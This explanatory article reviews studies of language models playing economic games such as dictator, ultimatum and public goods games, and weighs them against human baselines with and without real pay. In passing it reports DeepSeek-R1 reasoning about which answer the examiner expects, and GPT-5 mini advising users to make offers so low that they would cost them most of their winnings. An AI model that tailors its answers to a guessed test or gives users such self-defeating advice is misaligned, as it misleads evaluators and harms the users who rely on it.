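The chatbots' altruism also involved no sacrifice. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* defines altruism as intentionally bearing a cost to benefit somebody else. A chatbot that gives away $50 of imaginary money bears no cost and benefits nobody, and an experiment like this can't show whether it intends anything. Mei said in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better* that the games profile AI "through their actions, not just their words".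 But according to the same article, the researchers asked the chatbots "to describe their moves", and in a game without money, a chatbot does nothing beyond describing its move.

Nobody also asked the MobLab players which division they considered fair or what they would give if the money were imaginary. GPT-4's $50 matches the equal split that people commonly treat as the norm, whereas the students gave $26, so the dictator game favours the view that GPT-4 mirrored what people say rather than what they do. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had both said what was fair and played the game.

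Finally, the results concern particular models asked in a particular way. In the later presentation *AI Behavioral Science*, Mei, Xie and colleagues call a chatbot with its default settings "just one subject", however many answers it gives. When Wang and colleagues had their four models choose from 21 listed amounts instead of naming one freely, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons, even though the games and stakes were the same.

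## Do newer models still give more than people?

Some newer models give more than people, and some keep nearly everything. In studies published since 2025, the average share a model gives away ranges from nothing to about two-thirds, and rewording the prompt can shift a single model's average across most of that range. Mei and colleagues' 2023 finding that GPT-4 split everything equally therefore can't be generalized to other models or other kinds of prompt.

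### Ten models under instructions that favour keeping the money

Polachek and colleagues compared ten models with people who had played the ultimatum game for high stakes in villages in Northeast India. Andersen and colleagues (2011) had run that experiment, in which 916 people played for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, worth about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Proposers offered 19% of the sum on average, compared with about 40% in most other experiments. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, because Andersen and colleagues worded them to elicit low offers and included the selfish player's argument for offering as little as possible.

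Polachek and colleagues gave the models almost the same instructions, 150 times for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth. They added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator game, whose instructions also recommend giving the minimum. Andersen and colleagues never ran a dictator game, so there is no human figure for it. These are averages over the four stakes that people also faced:

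| | Given as dictator | Offered in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| People in India | No data | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |
| Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |

At every stake, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 offered more than people, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less. The other four offered more at some stakes and less at others. The paper's discussion lists Kimi K1.5 among the models that offered significantly more than people, which contradicts its tables. Two of the model names are also doubtful, because the models called GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 are listed with the technical identifiers of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

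Only GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 offered more when the other player could reject the offer. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models don't understand the strategic difference between the games. That may be too harsh, because the two sets of instructions differ in more than the right to reject. The ultimatum version includes a long argument that a sensible responder will accept anything, and a model that followed it would have no reason to offer more. This could explain Kimi K1.5's drop from 37% to 6%.

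The human proposers offered 24% of 20 rupees and 12% of 20,000, although only 24 people played for the largest sum. No model reproduced this decline. As dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees but only a fifth of 2,000. GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that offered a smaller share in the ultimatum game each time the stakes rose, and Polachek and colleagues suggest that it can take the size of the stakes into account. But most of the fall can be explained by offers that stayed close to the minimum. A player who always offers one rupee offers 5% of 20 rupees, 0.5% of 200 and 0.05% of 2,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's averages at those stakes were 5.9%, 1.3% and 0.3%, or roughly one, three and six rupees. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to act as people do, unless its offers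 start well above the minimum.

The instructions also began with a sentence telling the model to respond as if it were human. When the researchers repeated that sentence near the end of the ultimatum prompt, Kimi K1.5's offers rose by about 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by about 21. Sonnet 4.5's fell by about seven points, to exactly 30% every time. These shifts seem unlikely to reflect knowledge of how people behave, since the repeated sentence added no information.

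### Neutral wording and the system prompt

Without a recommendation to keep the money, most models give away more than people do. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in the dictator game with ten neutrally worded instructions, each repeated ten times. It also varied the amount, the unit and the *system prompt*, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. Most models centred on an equal split, and when they departed from it, they mostly gave away more than half. The exception was a small Qwen model, which kept the larger share more often than the others did. People give away about 28% on average, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by Engel cited in the paper.

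Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect. The much longer prompts that DeepSeek and xAI use for their own chatbots made several other companies' models more generous, even though those prompts contain no rules for dividing money with strangers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most erratic. It gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was also far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", though an abbreviation should not affect either a standard of fairness or a habit of conduct. Some of the swings may be measurement error, because each model converted its own written answers into numbers. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split in every variation.

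### Acting for oneself and advising somebody else

Assistants usually handle other people's money, so Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the ultimatum game both for themselves and as advisers to a person. The sums ranged from $10 to $10,000, and the responder was either a person or another AI. Across all these conditions, GPT-5 mini offered an average of 7.5% of the sum, Llama 3.3 70B offered 44%, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B offered 68%.

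The larger Llama's average obscures a large difference between its own offers and its advice. It offered about 92% of $10 on its own behalf but recommended about 20% when a user asked how much to propose. Both figures are rough regression estimates, and another of Araujo and Uhlig's regressions even puts the model's offer to a fellow AI at 101.7% of the money. But the drop is too large for that imprecision to explain. Three other models also recommended less as advisers than they offered on their own behalf, while Gemma and Mistral showed no clear difference on average. GPT-5 mini offered a person about 17% of $10 on its own behalf and recommended less than 2% to a user in the same position.

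One reading is that a model can be generous with money it will never have, while its training to be helpful makes it protect the user's money. But the advice was not good for the user. If people reject anything under a quarter of the sum, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, following GPT-5 mini's recommendations would cost a user facing a human responder more than 90% of the attainable winnings.

Araujo and Uhlig call offers of more than half "altruistic", but the models' stated reasons for them were mostly about avoiding rejection. Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 so that the other AI would be sure to accept. An equal split would have been nearly as safe and left the user with $5. This looks more like poor judgment about risk than kindness, although Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show what produced its offer.

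In some cases, who received the offer mattered as much as the sum. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) offered a person half at every stake when it played on its own behalf. Its offers to another AI fell from 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. The model seems to follow the norm of fairness with a human opponent but the textbook solution with an artificial one, at least when the sum is large.

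### Models trained to reason before they answer

Several of the models that keep the most are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out many intermediate steps before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning counterpart from the same company. Each model played each game 100 times, and the games were worded neutrally. In this table, the figure before the arrow is for the ordinary model and the figure after it is for the reasoning model.

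| | Given as dictator | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

In the dictator game, all four reasoning models gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts, but none clearly gave less than people, who give about 28% on average. Reasoning brought the models closer to how people act in this game, at least on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the four reasoning models cooperated far less than people usually do, and Claude cooperated far more.

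The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also changed how a single model answered. GPT-4o contributed to the public good in 96% of trials when it answered directly, and in 33% when it first had to write 15 steps of reasoning. Telling it to reflect on its answer, consider the outcomes and respond again lowered cooperation by about 58%. The experiment with written steps is better evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation in a one-round game, because asking a model to answer again may itself suggest that its first answer was wrong.

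Li and Shirado also tested longer games, in which groups of four played ten rounds without knowing the number in advance. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by exploiting their contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less, so the whole group earned less.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each per round. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without that option. People in a similar experiment had contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7, but the other three non-reasoning models contributed only 13.7 to 14.9, so even most of the cooperative models gave less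 than people did. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2.

OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings for how long it reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run in which contributions varied widely, so the rise is uncertain, but there is no sign of the fall one would expect if more reasoning always made a model greedier.

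In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast between ordinary and reasoning models. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for 112 human participants. People's cooperation ranged from 18% to 43% as the payoffs changed, while GPT-4o's never fell below 94%, and raising the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 made no difference. Under the same prompts, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated.

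### Selfishness, game theory or an exam answer?

Models that keep everything may not have a stable selfish preference, which should show up across games. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 split the money almost equally as dictator but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking gave away less than a third as dictator but cooperated in 96. No single degree of selfishness fits both choices of either model.

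A selfish proposer who knew how people respond would also offer more than the models with the lowest offers did. In Polachek and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1's most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, GPT-5 mini explained one of its recommendations by saying that a rational responder should accept any positive amount, so "offering 1% maximizes our return". That would be true if both players were rational and cared only about their own money, but people usually reject offers that low, which leaves the proposer with nothing.

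Game-theoretic reasoning therefore explains more of this behaviour than selfishness does. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, o3-mini and o4-mini defected, expected the other player to defect, and accepted low offers as responders, as textbook game theory predicts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that the models whose contributions collapsed were more likely to mention Nash equilibrium and free-riding. One of o1-mini's explanations was that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff where nobody could enforce cooperation.

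The same study suggests that the generosity of ordinary models can be partly a mistake in arithmetic. Llama 3.3 70B justified contributing all 20 of its tokens by saying that this would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, so in a group of seven, a player who contributed 20 tokens got back fewer than five of them. Llama also cited possible rewards from other players, which is a sound reason in that game. But correct arithmetic would remove the first reason, and a model that stopped contributing because of it would be more accurate, not less kind.

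A third possibility is that models treat the game as an exam question and try to give the answer the examiner wants. Polachek and colleagues print two of DeepSeek-R1's chains of reasoning about dividing 20 rupees. In one, the model alternated between offers of 1, 5, 8 and 10 before settling on 5. The reasoning mentions that people often offer 30% to 50% and that the instructions pushed towards 1. It also includes the question of whether 1 was "the answer expected here" or whether the user wanted to see if the model understood the game theory.

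DeepSeek-R1's choices as dictator fit this explanation. It gave almost nothing when the instructions recommended giving the minimum, but it gave 28%, the same as the human average, under Li and Shirado's neutral wording. The recommendation may not have caused the difference, because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as using rupees in one and points in the other. Matching the human average also doesn't show that the model had learned the range of human conduct. Its gifts had a standard deviation of only four percentage points, whereas many people give nothing and many give half.

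Looking for the expected answer can't fully explain the models' behavior. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a narrative, which should look less like a textbook problem, and o1-mini's cooperation still broke down. The most plausible account combines the last two explanations. Reasoning models have learned to solve problems that have correct answers, and a money game has a well-known one if players care only about money. When the wording makes that solution prominent, the models tend to give it. A model that does so follows what economics textbooks prescribe for a selfish player, which differs from both what people profess and what most of them do.

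### Models released in 2026

Dictator-game results for models released in the second half of 2026 are hard to find, and some recent papers still use old models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) let people and two older models share 30 cents with somebody who had either relied on group statistics when judging others or treated the groups as equal. The median person gave nothing to the first kind of recipient and half to the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made those same choices every time, while GPT-4o's median was half for both. GPT-4o was therefore more generous than people only to the kind of recipient people disliked.

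A broader test, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), found that no model's giving in the dictator game matched the human benchmark. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model either never cooperated or cooperated far more often than people, who typically do so 20% to 50% of the time. Most models contributed close to what people do in the first round of a public goods game, but none did in the last round. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but seven of the eleven models with complete data contributed more.

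Successive versions of one company's model can also play differently. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing either to end the game by taking 75% of a shared sum or to let the game continue. GPT-5.1 tended to let it continue. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took the money at the third of six decisions or any later one. Gemma 4 31B and two smaller models took the money at almost every opportunity, which is close to the textbook solution of taking it at once.

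A model can choose differently when it can keep something for itself, even if the reward is imaginary. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models, including the company's flagship at the time, in a game where agents with arbitrary group labels hand out points. When the models had to give all the points to others, twelve favoured their own group, by a median of about six points. When they could keep points for themselves, the median fell to about two.

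## Does the comparison hold when people play for real money?

In the dictator game, GPT-4 gave half the money, which is more than either paid or unpaid people give on average. The difference is 24 percentage points with one human baseline but only 6 with another. GPT-3.5 gave 35%, slightly more than people who divided real money and less than people who divided imaginary money.

### Paid and unpaid dictators

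The usual figure for human generosity in the dictator game is 28.3%, the mean share given away in Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis. Engel combined more than 600 versions of the game, mostly from laboratories, where $5 to $10 is a traditional stake. The versions used different sums, recipients and instructions, so the result of a single experiment can differ considerably from the mean.

Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton (1994), in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*, compared paid with unpaid play. In the dictator game, unpaid players split the money equally more often and kept everything less often than paid players did. In the ultimatum game, payment had little effect on the average offer.

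Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, found the same contrast among 756 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. In the dictator game, players gave away 43.8% of their stake when their score earned them nothing and 33.2% when it was worth up to $1. Offers in the ultimatum game rose slightly with payment, from 46.1% to 49.7%, and payment made no significant difference in the trust game or the public goods game.

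Payment probably affects the dictator game more because generosity there only costs the player money, whereas a generous offer in the ultimatum game also makes rejection less likely. Hypothetical bias is therefore mainly a problem for the dictator game, which best separates the morality people profess from the way they act.

### One pound and five pounds

Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, found no such difference in average giving when only £1 was at stake. The 1,195 participants, all UK residents recruited through Prolific, gave away about 42% on average whether the money was real, imaginary, or real for one participant in ten.

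Paid and unpaid players chose differently in ways the averages don't show. Unpaid players were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely than paid players to choose an equal or nearly equal split, and 2 to 3 points less likely to give everything away. The share who kept the whole pound, about 10% overall, did not differ significantly between the groups. As a result, the unpaid answers varied less than the paid ones.

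Brañas-Garza and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people answer carelessly when nothing depends on the answer. But a reviewer pointed out that without real money, people who dislike unequal divisions may choose an equal split. The formula for a dictator's discomfort also predicts this.

In 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 308 new participants and £5. Paid players gave 31.4% and unpaid players 41.1%, and the unpaid answers again varied less. People with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave 42.4%, about the same as unpaid players. Brañas-Garza and colleagues infer that a payment must pass some threshold before people treat it as real money.

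A gradual effect would fit these results just as well. If the effect of payment grew in proportion to the sum, the 10-point difference at £5 would shrink to 2 points at £1. The £1 experiment had a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so it could easily have missed a difference of that size. The samples also differed. The average age was 32 in the first and 45 in the second, and only the first group had completed other money tasks beforehand.

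Neither a fixed threshold nor a proportional effect explains why a single dollar made such a difference on Mechanical Turk. One possible reason is that the dollar was two and a half times the participants' guaranteed fee of $0.40, whereas the British participants were dividing £1 after being promised £1.20. People seem to judge stakes by comparison. When Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, had the same people play prisoner's dilemmas for several different sums, the players cooperated more at the lower stakes, regardless of the absolute amounts. The effect of stakes also differed by country in a dictator game run by Raihani, Mace and Lamba (2013) for *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes*. Players from India were less generous with $10, but the amount had very little effect on players from the United States.

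### Do unpaid people know that they are unpaid?

Many people in hypothetical experiments think somebody might be paid. Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave another 299 people one of three descriptions of an imaginary £5 to divide. Before the participants divided it, the researchers asked them how likely it was that real money would be paid.

| Wording | Average estimated chance of payment | Expected no payment | Average gift |
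|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" dividing the money | 40% | 10% | £1.82 |
| The payment is "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% | £1.64 |
| The money "is not real" | 10% | 70% | £2.03 |

Only the difference between the last two gifts is statistically significant. The group told that the payment was "hypothetical" gave 33%, close to the 31% that people gave when playing for real money in the £5 experiment. But the unpaid players in that experiment had also read the word "hypothetical", and they gave 41%. The estimated hypothetical bias for £5 is therefore about 10 percentage points with the group that gave 41% and less than 2 with the group that gave 33%. Asking people about payment just before they chose may have made them wonder whether the money was real.

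People who were at least 90% sure of payment gave less, but there were only 24 of them and the difference could be chance. This doesn't fully support Brañas-Garza and colleagues' claim that people behaved exactly as their beliefs about payment would predict. The abstract of the published version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), says more cautiously that confusion about payment "potentially explains" why paid and unpaid players often behave alike. If it does, many older experiments have underestimated hypothetical bias, because some of their unpaid players were acting as though they might be paid.

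### Conflicting evidence

Other researchers have found little or no hypothetical bias in dictator games. In a 2008 experiment by Ben-Ner, Kramer and Levy, dictators playing for real money were slightly more generous than those making hypothetical choices, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues also count *Imagine being a nice guy* (Bühren and Kundt, 2015) among the studies that found no difference, although Bühren and Kundt concluded that payment matters. Both readings have some basis. The experiment gave 150 people in Hamburg three choices between fixed divisions of at most €1.50. In two of the choices, they could raise the other person's payoff without reducing their own, either to match their own or to exceed it. Equality cost them money only in the third, where they could keep €1 or split it equally.

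Of the unpaid participants, 21% chose equality all three times, compared with 2.5% of the paid ones. But payment moved people away from equality in both directions. Eight paid participants always chose the worst outcome for the other person, compared with one unpaid participant, and 62% of paid participants let the other person end up ahead, compared with 49% of unpaid ones, although this second difference could be chance. In the one choice where sharing cost money, a count from the published categories shows that about 33% of unpaid and 20% of paid participants shared, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance with so few people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unpaid people favour equality than that they are more generous.

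Studies disagree about whether unpaid answers also vary less than paid ones. They did in both Prolific experiments, but on Mechanical Turk, Amir and colleagues found significantly more variation among unpaid dictators than among paid ones. The difference may depend on how payment affects a particular group. Payment spreads the answers out if it leads people who would have split equally to keep everything, but it brings them closer together if it leads the most generous people to give less.

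The Prolific results show that people's choices can average near half and vary little simply because no real money is at stake. Many language models show the same pattern. But unpaid people still vary far more than GPT-4, which split the money equally in all 30 of its conversations. Even if 70% of people chose an equal split, the chance that 30 people picked at random would all do so is about 1 in 44,000.

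### What were the students playing for?

Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT with students on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments where instructors decide the rewards. Some instructors tie grades to performance, but most choices earn the players no money. The claim that chatbots are more generous than people is therefore probably based on a comparison with mainly hypothetical human choices.

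The students' average gift of 26% is therefore surprisingly low. It is below Engel's mean for the laboratory and far below what unpaid people gave on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Students in an economics class may treat imaginary dollars like points in a game and try to collect them because that seems to be the goal. Age, coursework and the possibility of a grade could also matter. Whatever the explanation, these students' gifts are a poor measure of both what people profess and what they do with real money.

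The choice of baseline makes a large difference to how generous the two chatbots look in the dictator game:

| Human baseline | Average gift | GPT-4 (50%) | GPT-3.5 (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobLab students, mostly unpaid | 26% | 24 points more | 9 points more |
| Engel's meta-analysis | 28% | 22 points more | 7 points more |
| Prolific, £5, paid | 31% | 19 points more | 4 points more |
| Mechanical Turk, $1, paid | 33% | 17 points more | 2 points more |
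| Prolific, £5, unpaid | 41% | 9 points more | 6 points less |
| Mechanical Turk, unpaid | 44% | 6 points more | 9 points less |

The chatbots divided a different sum, $100, and unpaid people might be less generous with an imaginary $100 than with an imaginary £5. There is little sign of this between £1 and £5, where the unpaid averages were almost identical.

To find out whether the model itself is unusual, researchers should compare it with unpaid people, because they and the model are both answering a hypothetical question. Most of GPT-4's apparent generosity disappears in that comparison. But GPT-4 gives far more than paid people do, so it would be a poor substitute for them in a study.

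How generous newer models seem also depends on whether the people they are compared with played for real money. In Li and Shirado's experiment, the four ordinary models gave 41% to 50% as dictators, which is close to what people give when the money is imaginary. Three of the four reasoning models gave 28% to 32%, which is typical of people playing with real money but low for people playing with imaginary money.

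In the games where payment matters less, the result can still reverse depending on which people the chatbots are compared with. Amir and colleagues used a public goods game with the same number of players and the same returns as MobLab's. Their participants, adults on Mechanical Turk, paid in 68% of their money, compared with 45% for the MobLab students, 52% for GPT-4 and 56% for GPT-3.5. The chatbots were thus more cooperative than the classroom students but less cooperative than the Mechanical Turk adults. The result for repaying trust depends less on the comparison group. Receivers on Mechanical Turk returned 40% of what they held, almost the same share as the MobLab students, whereas GPT-4 returned 59% and GPT-3.5 returned 75%.

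### Equal averages, different reactions

Paid and unpaid people might react differently to a change in the game even if they gave the same amount on average. Fitzgerald (2024) argues in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* that economists have overlooked this when citing equal averages as a reason not to pay participants.

Suppose people playing for real money give 40% of $10 but only 20% of $100, while people playing for hypothetical money give 30% of both. Both groups give 30% on average, but only the real-money group gives a smaller share when the sum is larger. A model that always gave 30% would match both averages but, like the hypothetical-money group, would not change the share it gave as the stakes rose.

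Fitzgerald writes the general case as an equation. Let D be 1 if the experimenter makes the change in question (here, raising the sum to $100) and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if the money is imaginary and 0 if it is real:

share given = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃DS

In the example, α is 40, β₁ is −20, β₂ is −10 and β₃ is 20. If half of the participants face each sum, imaginary money changes the average gift by β₂ + ½β₃, which is zero. But it adds β₃, or 20 percentage points, to the effect of raising the sum. An experiment that varies only whether people are paid can't measure β₃, because that requires varying the sum too.

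Fitzgerald reanalysed an experiment by Ceccato and colleagues (2018) that varied both payment and wording. Dictators divided five euros between an envelope for themselves and one for another participant. The money started either in their own envelope, so they had to give some away, or in the other person's, so they had to take it. Imaginary stakes raised the average gift by 9.3 percentage points. They also lowered the effect of the "give" version, relative to the "take" version, by about 9.5 points, but with 348 participants the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point drop to no change. The experiment therefore shows how imaginary stakes could change the measured effect of wording, but doesn't prove that they did.

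Much of the evidence about models concerns how they react to changes in the game. For instance, GPT-3.5 gave more when the prompt mentioned an onlooker, and most models did not offer less as the stakes rose. To judge whether these reactions resemble what people say or what they do, researchers need to know how the same changes affect paid and unpaid people separately, and can't rely on a model's average gift in the standard game instead.

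### Can a model be paid?

Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich tried to give models a real incentive in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*. OpenAI charges by the token for use of its models, and the researchers used these tokens as the currency. A model could share them with another AI agent, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. The most generous model gave other AI agents about as much as people give one another, but substantially less to the experimenter or the charity.

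Tokens cost real money, but it isn't clear that a model loses anything by giving them up. A person who gives away £5 has £5 less to spend, whereas a chatbot can't save tokens for its next conversation, and extra tokens mainly benefit whoever is using it. A model may still choose the larger number when asked how many tokens to receive, but a model that has learned from text how people treat money would do so even if the tokens were fictional.

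A more basic difficulty is that telling a model the tokens are real can influence its choice, but actually transferring them cannot. If the same prompt were run twice and the tokens were transferred only the first time, the model would receive identical text both times, so the probabilities of its answers would be identical too. People also act on what they believe, but they have reason to care whether the belief is true because they will have the money afterwards.

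Telling a model that the money is real might still change its answers by making it draw more on text such as reports of paid experiments than on advice about sharing. Researchers could test this by varying only whether the prompt calls the money real. The evidence so far suggests this may make little difference, since GPT-4o cooperated just as often when Lu and colleagues raised the stated value of a point. Developers could also reward a model during training for keeping more, but this would teach it a new habit rather than reveal its existing one.

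A closer equivalent to payment would be a resource that the model needs for its work. Researchers could give an agent a difficult task and a limited number of tokens, tell it that sharing them might leave it unable to finish, and let it choose how many to give to another agent. A refusal, however, might reflect loyalty to the user who set the task more than selfishness.

Johnson and Obradovich published a later version of the study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. According to a Tech Xplore article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the study's findings suggest that language models "simulate" altruism in specific social experiments, which is a safer claim than saying they are altruistic.

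### An experiment with three groups

The cleanest test would give the same instructions to a model and to people from one population, randomly assigned to play with or without real money. If the unpaid people gave more than the paid people, a model whose answers resembled those of the unpaid group would be good evidence that it mirrors what people say they would do, while one that resembled the paid group would be closer to how people act. If the two groups behaved alike, as they did on average with £1, the game could not separate the two possibilities, however closely the model matched them.

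Brañas-Garza and colleagues' results suggest that £5 for every paid dictator would work better than £1 or a one-in-ten chance of £5. The researchers should tell unpaid participants that the money is not real, since the word "hypothetical" leaves most of them expecting some chance of payment. They should ask participants what they expected only after the division, so that the questions don't influence it. They could also ask a separate group what division is fair, because people may profess a stricter rule than they say they would follow themselves.

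The comparison should include how often people and the model give nothing, half or everything, as well as the average amount they give, because a model can match people's average without matching any of their choices.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. The gifts in Ceccato and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, about 90 people in each human group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and the paid group would need £450 in total to divide. Testing whether payment also changes how people react to something else, such as a larger sum or an onlooker, would take four groups of about 180 people each.

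## Why do models' choices vary less than people's?

People asked how they would divide $100 give different answers, but a language model asked many times often repeats itself. *Variance collapse* means that a model's repeated or simulated answers vary far less than answers from different people. Part of the difference comes from comparing one model with many people. The rest seems to come mainly from training, which can leave a chatbot with one preferred answer to a question that people answer in several ways.

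### Two kinds of spread

Mei and colleagues point out that most of their human data consist of one answer per student, so the spread shows how students differ from one another, while the spread of a chatbot's 30 answers shows how much a single chatbot's answers vary. They suggest that one person asked repeatedly might vary about as little, so they say a difference between the two distributions is not informative on its own.

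Suppose 100 people each divide $100 once. Thirty give nothing, 20 give $25 and 50 give $50. The mean gift is $30, and the standard deviation, which measures how far gifts typically lie from the mean, is about $21.8. Because each person answers only once, the data can't show whether people have fixed habits, and would each give the same amount 30 times in a row as GPT-4 did, or are all alike and choose at random with the same odds.

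To find out whether a model is unusually rigid, researchers should compare it with one person who answers repeatedly. That comparison is imperfect because people remember their earlier answers, while a model in a new conversation usually doesn't. But it is fair to compare a model's answers with the spread between people if researchers use those answers in place of a sample of people, because a sample that lacks the usual variety is a bad substitute, whatever the cause. It is also fair if someone claims that the model's own choices reproduce the range of human conduct.

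### A test that rewards the commonest choice

This table adds three models to the example. One always gives $50, another always gives $30, and a third gives $0, $25 and $50 as often as the people do. The average distance is how far people's gifts would have to move, on average, to turn the human distribution into the model's. The last column previews the test that Mei and colleagues used.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Average distance from people | Wins, ties and losses in the test |
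|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives $50 | $50 | $0 | $20 | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| Always gives $30 | $30 | $0 | $20 | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Copies the human shares | $30 | $21.8 | $0 | 31%, 38%, 31% |

The model that always gives $30 matches the human mean exactly, yet it is as far from the human distribution as the model that always gives $50. To match the first model, 30 people would have to change their gifts by $30, 20 by $5 and 50 by $20. To match the second, 30 people would have to change their gifts by $50 and 20 by $25. In both cases the changes total $2,000, or $20 per person. Any constant gift between $25 and $50 is equally far from the human distribution, and no constant gift is closer.

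For their Turing test, Mei and colleagues drew one choice by a chatbot and one by a student, and the choice that was more common among students won. In the example, $50 is the most common gift, so the model that always gives $50 ties with the half of people who also give it and beats everyone else. Nobody gives $30, so the model that always gives the mean, $30, loses every time. The model that copies people's choices perfectly wins only as often as it loses, so it scores as less human than the model that always gives $50.

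GPT-4's results show the same effect. As proposer in the ultimatum game, it offered $50 every time, won 66% of the comparisons and tied the other 34%. When Mei and colleagues compared students with one another, each side won about 40%. In the dictator game, GPT-4 also gave $50 every time, but it won 46% and lost 34%, so about a third of the students must have made a more common choice than an equal split, probably giving nothing.

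Mei and colleagues describe the problem in a footnote. They imagine an interrogator who also knows how the chatbot plays and works out whether a choice is more likely to come from it or from a person. They write that a chatbot that always makes the most common human choice would win or tie in their test but always lose to this interrogator. In the example, the first model always gives $50, while a person does so half the time. An interrogator who starts out undecided and sees a gift of $50 should therefore put the chance that it came from the machine at two in three. (If the interrogator sees both players' choices and the person also gave $50, the result is actually a tie.) Mei and colleagues kept the original test because Turing's interrogator has no such knowledge of the machine. That is a reasonable reading of Turing, but it means a chatbot can pass by making typical choices even if those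 choices don't vary.

### Trust games and shekels

In Ou and colleagues' single-round trust game, the chatbots and the women sent similar amounts on average, but the women's choices had twice the standard deviation of each chatbot's. The 82 women made six choices each, 492 in total, so their figure combines differences between women with variation in each woman's own choices. The chatbots' figure is harder to interpret because each chatbot wrote 30 games in one reply, so its later choices could depend on its earlier ones.

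The narrow spread also affects statistical tests. Claude sent 8% to 12% more than the other two chatbots, and this small difference was statistically significant because each chatbot's choices varied so little. Differences between the chatbots and the women were not significant, partly because the women's choices varied so much.

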